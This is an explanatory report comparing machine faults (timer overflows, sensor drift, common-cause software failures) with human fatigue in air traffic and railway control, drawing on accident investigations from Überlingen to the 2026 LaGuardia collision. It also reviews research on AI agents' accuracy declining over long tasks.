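The radio failure lasted more than three hours. Aircraft came too close to each other at least five times, and about 800 flights were cancelled, delayed or diverted. The radar kept working, so controllers could watch aircraft converge but could not warn the pilots. In two cases, large airliners came too close to small corporate jets, and at least one pilot had to take corrective action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Human Errors Silenced Airports*. The FAA said lives were never at risk. In a statement quoted in The New York Sun's *Computer Glitch Leads to Havoc in the Skies*, it blamed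 the outage on a failure to follow its procedures.

Under those procedures, one missed reset was enough to let the system shut down. Resets were due every 30 days, so if technicians skipped one, the next fell on day 60, ten days after the shutdown. With resets every 24 days, they could have missed one and still done the next in time, on day 48.

A similar fault affected the Boeing 787. Its generator control units contain a counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, according to an FAA directive in the Federal Register (2015). The directive doesn't give the counter's size, but the figure fits a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second. Such a counter uses one bit for the sign, so it can count only to about 2³¹, which takes 248.55 days.

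When the counter overflows, the unit goes into a failsafe mode. If ground staff had switched on all four main units at the same time, all four would enter this mode together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. The FAA warned that the crew could then lose control. Having four generators would not prevent this power loss, but switching the units on a day apart would have spread the failures over several days.

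Boeing found this fault in laboratory testing. The FAA then required airlines to power down each aircraft at least every 120 days, at an estimated cost of $85 each time. This interval leaves more margin for error than the one in Los Angeles, because an airline that missed one shutdown could still do the next, on day 240, before the counter ran out. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required new software that made these shutdowns unnecessary.

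The 787 needed restarts for other reasons too. AVweb's *Dreamliner Reset AD Issued* describes a 2016 directive about a fault that could reset all three flight control modules at once after more than 21 days of continuous power. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) covers a fault that would be harder to notice. After 51 days, the aircraft could lose the function that checks for out-of-date data. If a network switch also failed, the pilots' displays could show the wrong airspeed or altitude as though it were valid.

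Regular restarts prevent all these failures, but somebody has to remember to do them, and in a control room something else has to do the machine's work during the restart. A restart is easier to arrange for an aircraft parked overnight than for a radio system that controllers use around the clock.

### Sensors and models that get worse

Other machines decline gradually. Trees and bushes can grow in front of a roadside radar unit, and the Office of Rail and Road has recommended that National Highways find a reliable way to measure how this changes the area the radar covers. The company requires radar to cover at least 95% of its all lane running motorways. In 2025 it was still developing ways to track changes in coverage.

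A sensor can also move slightly out of position. If a radar unit turns by one degree on its mounting and nobody corrects for it, it will misplace a car 250 m away by about 4.4 m, more than the width of a lane. The unit might still detect every stopped car but report some of those in live lanes as being in an emergency area.

Annual tests may not detect a gradual decline in detection rate. National Highways tests each stretch of motorway for 24 hours a year, and in 2025 an average of 37 vehicles stopped on each stretch during its test. If the true detection rate on a stretch fell from 85% to 75%, the expected number of detections would fall from about 31 to 28. Chance alone often produces a difference that large. Longer tests would help. So would a fixed reflector beside the road that each unit had to detect every few minutes, because engineers would know within the hour if a branch grew in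 front of it.

Software trained on examples can become less accurate without being modified, because the conditions it observes change. Suppose a camera system detects 90% of stopped vehicles of the types in its training data, but only 40% of a new type of delivery vehicle. The overall detection rate is 87.5% when the new type makes up 5% of traffic, and falls to 75% when it makes up 30%. Engineers who kept testing the system on their original recordings would still measure 90%, and would need to test it on recent footage to notice the decline.

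An operator who had never seen the new vehicle would probably still see that something had stopped in the road. Radar would probably detect it too, since it can do so without identifying the object.

### Equipment out of service on English motorways

National Highways counts equipment as available when it is online and has no faults or outages. The table shows averages of the monthly figures the Office of Rail and Road published for 2025, converted into days out of service per year. Early in the year, the company had switched off up to 14% of its equipment for roadworks, so the figures for those months are less reliable.

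| Equipment | Average availability | Days out of service per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped-vehicle radar | 98.7% | 5 |
| Cameras | 98.1% | 7 |
| Traffic-flow detectors | 96.2% | 14 |
| Speed and lane signals | 93.4% | 24 |
| Message signs | 90.8% | 34 |

The radar is among the most reliable equipment on the road. It is out of service 1.3% of the time, which lowers a detection rate of 85% to about 84%. The radar therefore misses far more vehicles while it is working than because it is broken. Availability doesn't measure how well a device is working, so a radar unit hidden behind a bush could still count as available.

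The message signs are much less reliable, which limits the benefit of better detection. If closing a lane depended on one radar unit, one camera and one signal, and each failed independently, all three would be working only about 90% of the time. Most of that shortfall would remain if a person did the detecting, because an operator needs the same signals to close the lane.

However, failures often aren't independent. The all lane running motorways had 280 power or system outages in 2025, each of which could affect several devices at once. Of these, 207 were power cuts, up from 146 the year before, and 73 were system outages, down from 120. On 28 June, a power cut on the M25 disabled the radar, traffic-flow detectors, cameras, signs and signals along about 1.3 km of road for more than 33 hours. Operators therefore could not use the cameras to make up for the loss of radar.

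The widest outage among the regulator's examples, on 2 April, lasted only three and a half hours. A system fault cut off all of National Highways' motorway cameras except those in two tunnels, and later all its emergency roadside telephones. The company lowered speed limits and sent out traffic officers to patrol in place of the failed equipment, as it also did on the M25 in June.

Most outages are much smaller. The longest power outage that the Office of Rail and Road reviewed for 2024 lasted 28 days but affected only eight devices at a single junction. Planned outages are also easier to cover for than unexpected ones. The share of power outages that were planned has risen from 29% to 44% as National Highways has moved to metered electricity supplies, for which the network operator must give notice of planned work. In July 2025, maintenance on the company's traffic management software disabled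 roadside technology for one night from 11 pm to 5:30 am, the hours when a tired operator would most benefit from automatic help.

### AI agents on long tasks

An AI agent that manages traffic has to remember what it has already done, unlike a camera detector, which can treat each image separately. Recent experiments have tested whether language models get less reliable as a task goes on, a decline some researchers call fatigue. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) uses the term for a progressive loss of performance within one run, including worse adherence to instructions, and proposes a "Fatigue Index" based partly on how much attention the model still gives its original instructions.

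The resemblance to human tiredness is limited. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) argues that the human vigilance decrement arises from attention and physiology, and has no obvious equivalent in a model that keeps no internal state between predictions. Restarting such a model with a short, correct input removes any problem the long input caused, whereas giving a tired person a fresh set of notes does not relieve the tiredness.

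In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had nine models follow a hidden chain of links, where each step revealed the next. Seven models succeeded every time when the chain had 2 steps, but between 0% and 33% of the time when it had 16.

A large part of this drop would happen without any fatigue. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, it completes H steps without a mistake with probability r^H. An agent that makes one decision a minute makes 480 in an eight-hour shift. If its chance of getting each decision right stays at 99.9%, it has a 38% chance of making at least one mistake, as would a person with the same constant error rate. To find out whether an agent is tiring, researchers need to check whether later steps go wrong more often than earlier ones.

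Mittal found that in long runs, the agents' average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Each step depended on the previous ones and the agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so one early mistake could make many later steps wrong. The fall may therefore reflect mistakes carried forward more than a growing tendency to make new ones.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three models over 100-turn conversations, keeping the questions equally difficult throughout. The models had to track things such as warehouse stock or spending against a budget, and answer a question at every turn. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns when the models had the full conversation, including their own earlier replies. When a separate program replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy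 was 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

A supervisor who judged such an agent by how confident and consistent it sounded would probably miss the decline. Its replies remained mostly coherent, and repeated replies to the same question became more alike even as they became less accurate, although Şenol had complete data on this for only one model. None of the warning measures tested gave reliable warning across models before accuracy fell.

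The two experiments' results seem to conflict on the remedy. In Mittal's tests, shortening the history made performance decline faster. The results may differ because Şenol's summary was always correct, while Mittal's agents lost part of the record of their own work. The radio test over San Francisco Bay also suggested that the record's accuracy matters. An agent in a control room could get an accurate record from the signalling system or radar.

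The size of the decline depends on the model and the task. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building websites through conversation, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did much worse in later turns, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled long conversations relatively well. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analysed 23,392 runs and found that every model did worse overall on longer tasks. Performance fell sharply on long software tasks, but agents scored 0.81 on both short and long document-processing tasks.

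Mittal and Şenol tested models older or smaller than the best ones available in late 2026, so the sizes of their effects probably don't apply to current systems. A stronger model may just take longer to make its first serious mistake. There is also little evidence about performance over a full shift. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks last minutes and treats reliability over many hours or days as an open question. A useful test would have an agent direct simulated traffic for eight hours, with the same set of conflicts in the first and last hours.

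### The British flight-planning failure of 2023

Running two identical machines protects against a worn-out part but not against an error in their shared software. On 28 August 2023, the system that processes flight plans for British air traffic control failed along with its backup. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traced the failure to the plan for one flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

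The software had to find where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. It identified the entry point, then rejected two possible exit points because they weren't in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan included DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted Deauville as the exit point and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it. Because this was impossible, the system disconnected itself to avoid passing corrupt data to controllers.

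The backup took over, received the same plan and failed in the same way. Both systems had shut down within about 20 seconds. They were in separate rooms with separate power supplies and data feeds, but ran the same software on identical hardware, which made this a common-cause failure.

The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans without encountering this combination of circumstances. If failures occurred at random, 15 million successes would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about one in five million plans. A system that failed once in five million plans would break down about every 260 days at 800 plans an hour, a typical busy rate.

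Restarting the system didn't help because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue. Each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan again and shut down. After more than four hours, NATS contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, which identified a solution within about 30 minutes. Engineers moved the plan into a separate queue, which allowed automatic processing to resume.

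In the meantime, staff entered flight data by hand, which cut capacity from about 800 flight plans an hour to 60. Controllers had up to four hours of stored, processed data, but it became less accurate as flights changed, so NATS restricted the number of aircraft. The review found no reported safety incidents directly caused by the failure. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people, and the review put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

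Earlier checks could have prevented this failure. NATS's design specified how the software should deal with duplicate codes, but the manufacturer left out the necessary logic, and neither company's testing caught the omission. Running different software on the backup might also have helped. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the review that developing and testing a second version is expensive.

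### How these failures differ from fatigue

Tired operators and failing machines need different safeguards, because their problems develop and spread differently.

| Problem | Onset | Who or what it affects | Warning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human fatigue | Usually gradual, but a person can fall asleep suddenly | One person, or much of a night shift | Sometimes visible to colleagues | Sleep |
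| Counter overflow | Sudden, after a fixed time | Every unit switched on together | Usually none | Restart, then new software |
| Overgrown or misaligned sensor | Usually gradual | One unit | Silent without a test | Clearing or realignment |
| Conditions a model has not met | Gradual or sudden | Every copy of the model | Often silent | New training or a different sensor |
| Mistakes in an AI agent's history | Builds up within one run | One agent, and whatever relies on it | Often silent | A correct record |
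| Faulty flight plan | Sudden | Main system and backup | An alarm | Removing the plan, then correcting the software |

Fatigue is in some ways easier to plan for than machine faults. Managers know that people will be less alert late in a night shift, and can bring in a rested colleague who doesn't have exactly the same weaknesses. Engineers can calculate the exact day a counter will fail, but only if they know the fault exists. Replacing the machine with an identical one doesn't help if the new one receives the same bad input.

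A software correction can permanently remove a fault from every machine, as the Boeing 787's new generator software did, whereas people get tired again the next day however much they sleep.

Machines that run without rest still depend on technical staff, who can forget a task or be away from the site. The Los Angeles radio system relied on a technician remembering to reset it. During the flight-planning failure, the engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home because of the holiday and took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS calculated that keeping engineers of that grade on site at both its main centres at all times would require 102 more staff and cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. According to the review, this might not be justified all year round, but there was a case for it during the busy summer months.

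## Accident investigations

Accident investigators recover recordings, reconstruct events to the second and interview the people who were there. Their reports can therefore show which step of the response chain failed, what each person knew and what each safeguard did. The reports can't show how often operators or machines prevent accidents, because investigators mostly study accidents that happened.

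Readers can use accident reports to test the arguments for automation one accident at a time. For example, they can work out whether an alarm ten seconds earlier would have stopped the train, or whether anyone involved was tired. Both answers are judgements, the first about something that never happened, so they are less certain than the timeline.

### The runway collision at LaGuardia

On the night of 22 March 2026, a regional jet flying for Air Canada hit a fire truck while landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital. The controller had cleared the truck and the six vehicles following it to cross the runway towards another aircraft that had declared an emergency.

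The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, has not determined a cause. AVweb's *Business Jet Takes Off Without Clearance At LaGuardia* reported that the investigation was still open in October. The times below come from the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*.

| Time | Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | 137 | The controller clears the jet to land |
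| 23:35:47 | 97 | Another transmission blocks the vehicles' first radio call |
| 23:36:44 | 40 | The controller asks which vehicle needs to cross |
| 23:36:51 | 33 | Red runway entrance lights come on in front of the vehicles |
| 23:37:04 | 20 | The controller clears the vehicles to cross |
| 23:37:07 | 17 | The lead truck starts to move |
| 23:37:12 | 12 | The controller first tells the truck to stop |
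| 23:37:17 | 7 | The jet touches down and the truck has passed the stop line |
| 23:37:20 | 4 | The controller tells the truck to stop again |
| 23:37:21 | 3 | The red lights go out |
| 23:37:24 | 0 | The jet hits the truck |

The tower had a surface radar system called ASDE-X, which combines radar with transponder signals to show controllers where aircraft and vehicles are. It should also sound an alarm when two of them are about to collide on a runway, but it gave none that night. None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, and they were waiting so close together that their radar echoes kept merging and separating. The display showed two targets instead of seven, and the software couldn't track any of the vehicles reliably enough to predict a collision. AIN (2026) reported that neither target crossed onto the runway in a replay of the display.

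The same system correctly switched on the red entrance lights, which required only the jet's track, whereas an alarm required the truck's track as well. Requiring a confident track presumably prevents many false alarms, but it also makes the system least helpful when several vehicles without transponders bunch together, as they do in an emergency.

The lights stayed on for 30 seconds, from before the clearance until the truck was about to enter the runway. The crew should have stopped at them despite the clearance, and the NTSB has not explained why they didn't. The lights go out two or three seconds before a landing aircraft reaches each crossing. A vehicle waiting at the stop line should still be safe, because it would need longer than that to reach the runway, but this truck was already moving at nearly 50 km/h.

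The time an alarm in the tower could have saved depends on what would have triggered it. Software that checked the meaning of the controller's radio clearance could have raised an alarm at 23:37:05, before the truck moved. An alarm triggered by the truck's movement might have come at 23:37:08, four seconds before the controller first told its driver to stop. An alarm triggered by the truck crossing the stop line would have come several seconds after the controller had noticed the danger himself.

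The truck still had room to stop after the first instruction, although an earlier warning would have helped. At 23:37:11 it was about 125 m from the runway and travelling at 18 km/h. If the crew had taken four seconds to hear the instruction and react, and the truck had then braked at 3 m/s², it would have stopped more than 50 m short of the runway. By the second instruction it was travelling at 47 km/h with just over 30 m left. It would have needed about 28 m to stop if the driver had braked instantly, and 41 m with a one-second reaction time.

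The truck's turret operator told investigators that he heard "stop stop stop" on the tower frequency but didn't know who it was for. He then heard the truck's call sign, realised the instruction was for them, and noticed that they had entered the runway. The controller had detected the hazard in time, but the crew understood his warning too late. An alarm in the tower would have relied on the same radio call to reach them, whereas an alert in the cab or automatic brakes would not. The truck had a tablet that could warn its crew they were approaching a runway, but it couldn't detect an impending collision.

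The jet was still 3.7 nautical miles away when another transmission blocked the vehicles' first call. If the call had got through, the controller might have had time to send the vehicles across before the jet arrived. A request sent to his screen would not have needed a free radio frequency, and would have required much simpler technology than an AI controller.

### Workload and staffing in the LaGuardia tower

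There is no published evidence that fatigue contributed to the collision. The controller had about 18 years' experience and had been at his position for 42 minutes. He was giving instructions on both the runway and ground frequencies because the only other controller in the tower was coordinating the response to the emergency. People in most vigilance experiments, by contrast, watch a quiet screen.

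The tower was also unusually busy. AP's *Fire truck in LaGuardia crash lacked equipment* reported that delays had pushed the number of flights after 10 pm to more than double the number scheduled, and that a dozen flights had arrived since 11. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy cited the heavy workload and told reporters not to assume that distraction was to blame.

These conditions support the attention argument, since a machine can watch the runway more continuously than a person working two frequencies. But the machine the tower already had for watching the runway couldn't track the truck.

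More staff might have helped too. In August 2026 the FAA found that two other controllers had left work an hour early that night, and it moved to dismiss them, according to ABC7 New York's *2 air traffic controllers left early* (2026). After a similar accident at LaGuardia in 1997, controllers were under orders not to combine positions before midnight. However, the NTSB's preliminary report describes two controllers as the normal number for that shift. It isn't clear that the two who left would still have been on duty at 23:37.

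In May 2025, ten months before the collision, the FAA encouraged airports to fit vehicles with transponders. The Port Authority, which runs LaGuardia, started a trial at Newark that December. It has since decided to equip vehicles at Newark, LaGuardia and John F. Kennedy airports (CBS News, *Deadly LaGuardia Airport crash investigation prompts Port Authority to install transponders*). Rick Castaldo, a retired FAA engineer who helped install earlier versions of the radar system, thought this was a good idea but said it was hard to know whether a transponder would have prevented the crash. His caution is justified, because even a prompt alarm would have come only a few seconds before the controller's warning, and the crew might have misunderstood the alarm too.

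### Bad Aibling and the power to override

On 9 February 2016, two passenger trains collided head-on near Bad Aibling in Bavaria, killing 12 people. The dispatcher had been playing a game on his phone. He was mistaken about where the trains were due to pass each other and let both onto the same single-track line.

The signalling system blocked a normal green signal, so the operator used a special signal, intended for equipment faults, that lets a train pass a red signal. When he realised his mistake, he sent an emergency radio call, but he selected the wrong recipients, so it never reached the drivers.

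The Bad Aibling collision is good evidence that people, unlike machines, get distracted. It is weaker evidence that the railway needed a machine to detect the danger, because the signalling had prevented the movement until the dispatcher overrode it. The signaller at Tinsley's crossing had bypassed a red signal in much the same way.

Railways need a way to override signals, or a single faulty sensor could trap a train between stations for hours. But they can make the override harder to misuse. The equipment could require a second person to agree, or block the override if there was positive evidence of an oncoming train. An emergency call could go to every train in the area by default, so that a frightened dispatcher wouldn't have to choose the recipients.

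In February 2023, 57 people died at Tempi in Greece after a stationmaster sent a passenger train onto the same track as an oncoming freight train. The line had no working automatic protection.

The collision at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999 is better evidence for the speed argument. Ahmadi Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Factors and Automation-Related Accidents in the Railway Industry*, describe how a train passed a red signal and hit a high-speed train coming the other way, killing 31 people. The signaller did not react promptly or send an emergency stop message to either train. The train that passed the signal had a warning system, but it made the same sound for a caution signal as for a red one, and the driver habitually cancelled it. If equipment had braked the train at the red signal, the signaller's reaction time would have mattered much less.

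In 2004, a tired freight train crew at Macdona, Texas, passed a stop signal and hit another train, an accident that Ahmadi Rad and colleagues also discuss. Chlorine escaped from a damaged wagon, and three people died. The cab had a device to check that the driver was alert, but it didn't go off because he was still moving the throttle and sounding the horn. Automatic braking at the signal would probably have helped here too. In both accidents, though, the automatic system would have been backing up the driver, so neither is an argument for removing people from the control room.

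### The undetected train at Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traced the collision to the automatic system that was supposed to keep trains apart.

Each section of track had a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, with an electrical signal running through the rails between them. A train's wheels short-circuit this signal. When the receiver stops getting it, the system registers the section as occupied.

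Five days before the accident, technicians replaced a component on a 225 m section of track and increased the transmitter's power. At the higher setting, the transmitter produced stray pulses that reached the receiver through the equipment racks instead of the rails. These pulses resembled the normal signal closely enough for the receiver to register the track as empty even when a train was there.

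For the next five days, the section failed to detect almost every train, but no trains collided. The system sent speed commands only to trains it had detected, and any train that received no command defaulted to 0 mph. Each undetected train therefore began to slow, coasted into the next section and continued normally once the system detected it again.

On the day of the accident, one driver was following another train closely and entered the section at only about 25 mph. His train stopped inside it because of a fail-safe rule that sets speed to zero by default. The rule normally protects trains, but this section was the only place nearby where the system couldn't detect one. The system registered the track as empty and commanded the train behind to accelerate to 55 mph.

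The driver of the second train, which was running automatically, could see part of the stopped train from about 360 m away and all of it from 143 m. The NTSB calculated that if she had applied the emergency brake as soon as the whole train came into view, she would still have hit it at about 24 mph. With a three-second delay, she would have hit it at about 44 mph.

These figures imply that the train needed roughly 180 m to stop from 55 mph, so a detector on the front would have had about seven seconds from the first partial view to recognise the obstacle and start braking. That is a long time for a computer, but the system would have had to recognise a partly hidden train on a curve, work out which track it was on, and override a speed command from the signalling system.

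Fatigue played no part in the accident, according to the NTSB. Both drivers had time off before their shifts, and the driver of the second train had been on duty for just over an hour. She would have experienced many automatic stops and restarts behind other trains, and had little reason to doubt that her train would stop automatically this time until she could see that the train ahead wasn't moving.

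### Eight thousand alarms a week

Metro's control-room operators couldn't have prevented the Fort Totten collision by watching their screens more closely. The screens used the same track sensors as the automatic system, so they were unreliable wherever those sensors were failing.

The software should have raised an alarm each time the faulty section gave a false reading. Across the network, it raised about 8,000 such alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds. Metro classed them as minor, so the software deleted each one after a minute if nobody had acknowledged it. It also deleted more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week that faulty sensors had created on the display.

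The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the operators. Its investigators also found it unclear how operators were supposed to respond to an alarm. This is a more serious problem than the false alarms from motorway radar, because an operator there could check a report in under a minute by turning a camera towards the reported car.

Fatigue would not have affected an automated system, but the system would still have needed a way to identify which of the 8,000 alarms mattered. Maintenance would have helped more, because about 100 of Metro's 3,000 track circuits produced more than half of the alarms. Repairing those circuits would have made the remaining alarms easier to investigate.

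After two near-collisions in 2005, Metro's engineers wrote a program that could find this type of fault. It searched past data for track sections that registered as empty too soon after a train moved onto them. The engineers recommended running it once a month. Managers told an official that staff were doing so, but he found no records of it.

Even a monthly check would have had only about a one-in-six chance of falling within the five days before the accident. A weekly check would have had about a 70% chance, and a daily check would have run several times. Continuous automated checks would have made more difference here than in any other accident described here, although they would have been monitoring another machine. The NTSB recommended that Metro analyse the data in real time and alert operators automatically.

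Technicians could also have found the fault by hand. After the 2005 near-collisions, Metro told them to also test the middle of each section, because a section could work at its ends and fail in between. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about the new test. The section at Fort Totten failed it when investigators tried it there.

### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. He was also guiding a delayed flight into another airport.

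The controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both aircraft descended, because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing that TCAS had contradicted it.

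Maintenance work that night had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert on the controller's radar screen. Controllers at a neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe received an automatic alert about two minutes before the collision and repeatedly phoned Zurich, but couldn't get through. A working alert in Zurich might therefore have given the controller more than an extra minute, when a single instruction to either aircraft would have been enough to prevent the collision.

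Überlingen is strong evidence for automatic alerts and for following TCAS instructions. If both crews had followed them, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. The accident also shows how adding a person to an automatic system can make it less safe, as in the earlier calculation where an operator rejects good advice. The Tupolev's crew had two conflicting instructions, seconds to choose between them, and rules that did not clearly give TCAS priority. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicts with the controller.

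A faster controller would also have helped, but only by acting before TCAS issued its instructions. After that, even a prompt order from the ground was dangerous. Alerting controllers automatically when TCAS issues an instruction would reduce that danger, provided the alert arrives before they speak.

### Driverless lines in degraded operation

When part of an automatic system fails, railways often have to run trains by hand, without some of the usual protection and in conditions staff rarely practise.

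On 24 May 2021, two trains collided head-on in a tunnel on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya line, injuring more than 200 people. One was carrying passengers and running automatically. The other was empty, and an employee was driving it manually after a fault in its control equipment. Malaysian government investigators attributed the collision mainly to human error, because the employee had driven the empty train in the wrong direction.

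A faster reaction in the control room might have reduced the damage, but a system that tracked the manually driven train and could stop it would have helped much more.

Ahmadi Rad and colleagues describe a derailment on London's Docklands Light Railway in March 2009. A faulty sensor had brought a train to an automatic halt, and the controller asked the employee on board to drive it slowly by hand and check the indicators showing which way the points were set. The points ahead were in the wrong position and their indicator was dark, but the employee didn't notice. The controller spotted the mistake on his display and made an emergency call just as the train derailed.

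A few seconds would have mattered there. But the ordinary automatic system would have prevented the movement, and the railway had switched it off for that train because a sensor had failed. The controller was also managing other trains, including one still running automatically that had requested a route across the same points.

A deadlier failure occurred in Wenzhou, China, in July 2011. After lightning damaged the signalling, a train stopped automatically on a section where the system could no longer detect it, as had happened at Fort Totten. The driver and the dispatcher tried to call each other but couldn't get through. Another train then ran into the back of the first, killing 40 people.

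Switching to manual control is sometimes safer. On an icy day in 1996, trains on the Washington Metro were sliding past their stopping points because the automatic braking wasn't suited to slippery track. One driver asked to turn off the automatic speed control but was refused. The train slid through Shady Grove station and hit a stationary train. The driver had information about the rails that the braking system did not use, but investigators later debated whether manual driving would have prevented the collision.

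Some failures produce no warning that the system is degraded. In October 2017, a computer on the Cambrian line in Wales restarted overnight and lost its data on temporary speed limits. The signallers' screen still showed the limits as loaded, so even well-rested signallers could have trusted it. A train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h instead of 30 km/h, but nobody was hurt.

### Comparing the accidents

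The table compares the five main cases. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause for LaGuardia, so the first error listed there is the earliest one that clearly put the truck in danger.

| Accident | First error or fault | What the machine could sense | Could it act? | Who could have recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, 2026 | Controller cleared vehicles across the path of a landing jet | The jet, but not the truck reliably | It lit red lights but couldn't stop the truck | The truck's crew or the controller |
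| Bad Aibling, 2016 | Dispatcher let two trains onto a single track | That the line wasn't clear | Yes, until the dispatcher overrode it | The dispatcher, with an emergency call that reached the drivers |
| Fort Totten, 2009 | Track circuit stopped detecting trains | Other trains, but not the stopped one | Yes, and it sent the second train forward | Technicians in the days before, and the driver only if she had braked very early |
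| Überlingen, 2002 | Controller noticed the conflict late | Both aircraft | It told the pilots what to do | The Tupolev's crew, by following TCAS |
| Kelana Jaya, 2021 | Employee drove a train the wrong way | The automatic train, but it couldn't fully protect the manual one | Not on the manually driven train | The driver or the control centre |

A person made the first clear error in four of the five accidents, and in the fifth it came from automatic equipment. These cases were chosen because they involved operators, so the count doesn't measure the relative danger of people and automation. It also depends on how far back the causes are traced. At Kelana Jaya, an equipment fault had put the employee in the cab, and at LaGuardia the vehicles lacked transponders long before the controller spoke.

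Distraction was clearly a cause only at Bad Aibling, and none of the five accidents is good evidence about fatigue. At LaGuardia and Überlingen, a controller had too much to do. In both accidents, a machine also correctly warned the people about to move into danger, but they continued. A faster sensor would have helped less there than a machine that could brake or steer.

Letting an automatic system move a vehicle without anyone's approval carries a risk. At Fort Totten, such a system accelerated a train towards a collision. Engineers can reduce the risk by letting an automatic safeguard stop a vehicle but not start one, though stopping in the wrong place can also be dangerous.

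### The accidents that didn't happen

When an operator prevents an accident, there is rarely an accident report. Washington's Metro had two such cases in June 2005, when a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect stopped trains. Two drivers in succession noticed that their automatic trains weren't slowing down, and braked. They estimated that they stopped about 15 m and 6 m short of the train in front.

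The danger almost went unrecorded because the first driver reported only a problem with speed commands. An engineer working on a different fault happened to overhear someone mention the emergency braking and asked to see the data. Records later showed that the same circuit had been failing intermittently since at least 1988.

On 7 October 2026, a business jet took off from LaGuardia, reportedly without clearance, while a Delta Connection flight was approaching an intersecting runway. The Delta crew broke off their landing, and the two aircraft passed about 1,000 feet apart. AVweb covered the incident in a few paragraphs, whereas the March collision has led to a federal investigation and a Senate bill.

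Because of this selection bias, accident reports can't show how often operators succeed in preventing accidents. Suppose investigators find 60 accidents in which an automatic system failed and the operator didn't recover in time. If there had been 600 failures in total, operators would have prevented 90% of the possible accidents, and if there had been 6,000, they would have prevented 99%, but the 60 reports would be the same in both cases.

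Accident reports also omit accidents that machines prevent. Red runway lights have presumably stopped drivers from entering occupied runways, and signalling regularly blocks routes that would bring two trains together. But machines often log their actions, while a driver who brakes early may not report it, so a comparison based on routine records could undercount accidents prevented by people more than those prevented by machines.

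Near-miss statistics are a better starting point. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Targets Airport Surface Safety* (Walsh, 2026) reports more than 500 runway incursions in the United States by early August 2026. The rate so far in 2026 is 26 per million take-offs and landings, or about one in 38,000, down from 33 per million in 2023, according to FAA figures quoted in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* (Daleo). Very few incursions end in a collision.

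These figures don't show why the other runway incursions didn't end in collisions. In many, no other aircraft was nearby, and in others a pilot, a controller or an alarm prevented a collision. For each serious incursion, the FAA could record who or what detected the conflict first, how much time remained, and whether the other safeguards would have worked. It could then estimate how many more collisions there would be without the controller or without the alarm.

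Voluntary reports would miss some cases, because people don't report hazards they never noticed and may be reluctant to admit their own mistakes. Surface radar and train control systems record movements even when no one reports a problem. Investigators could search those recordings for every close approach, as Metro's engineers did for failing track circuits, and then listen to the radio recordings to find out who intervened.
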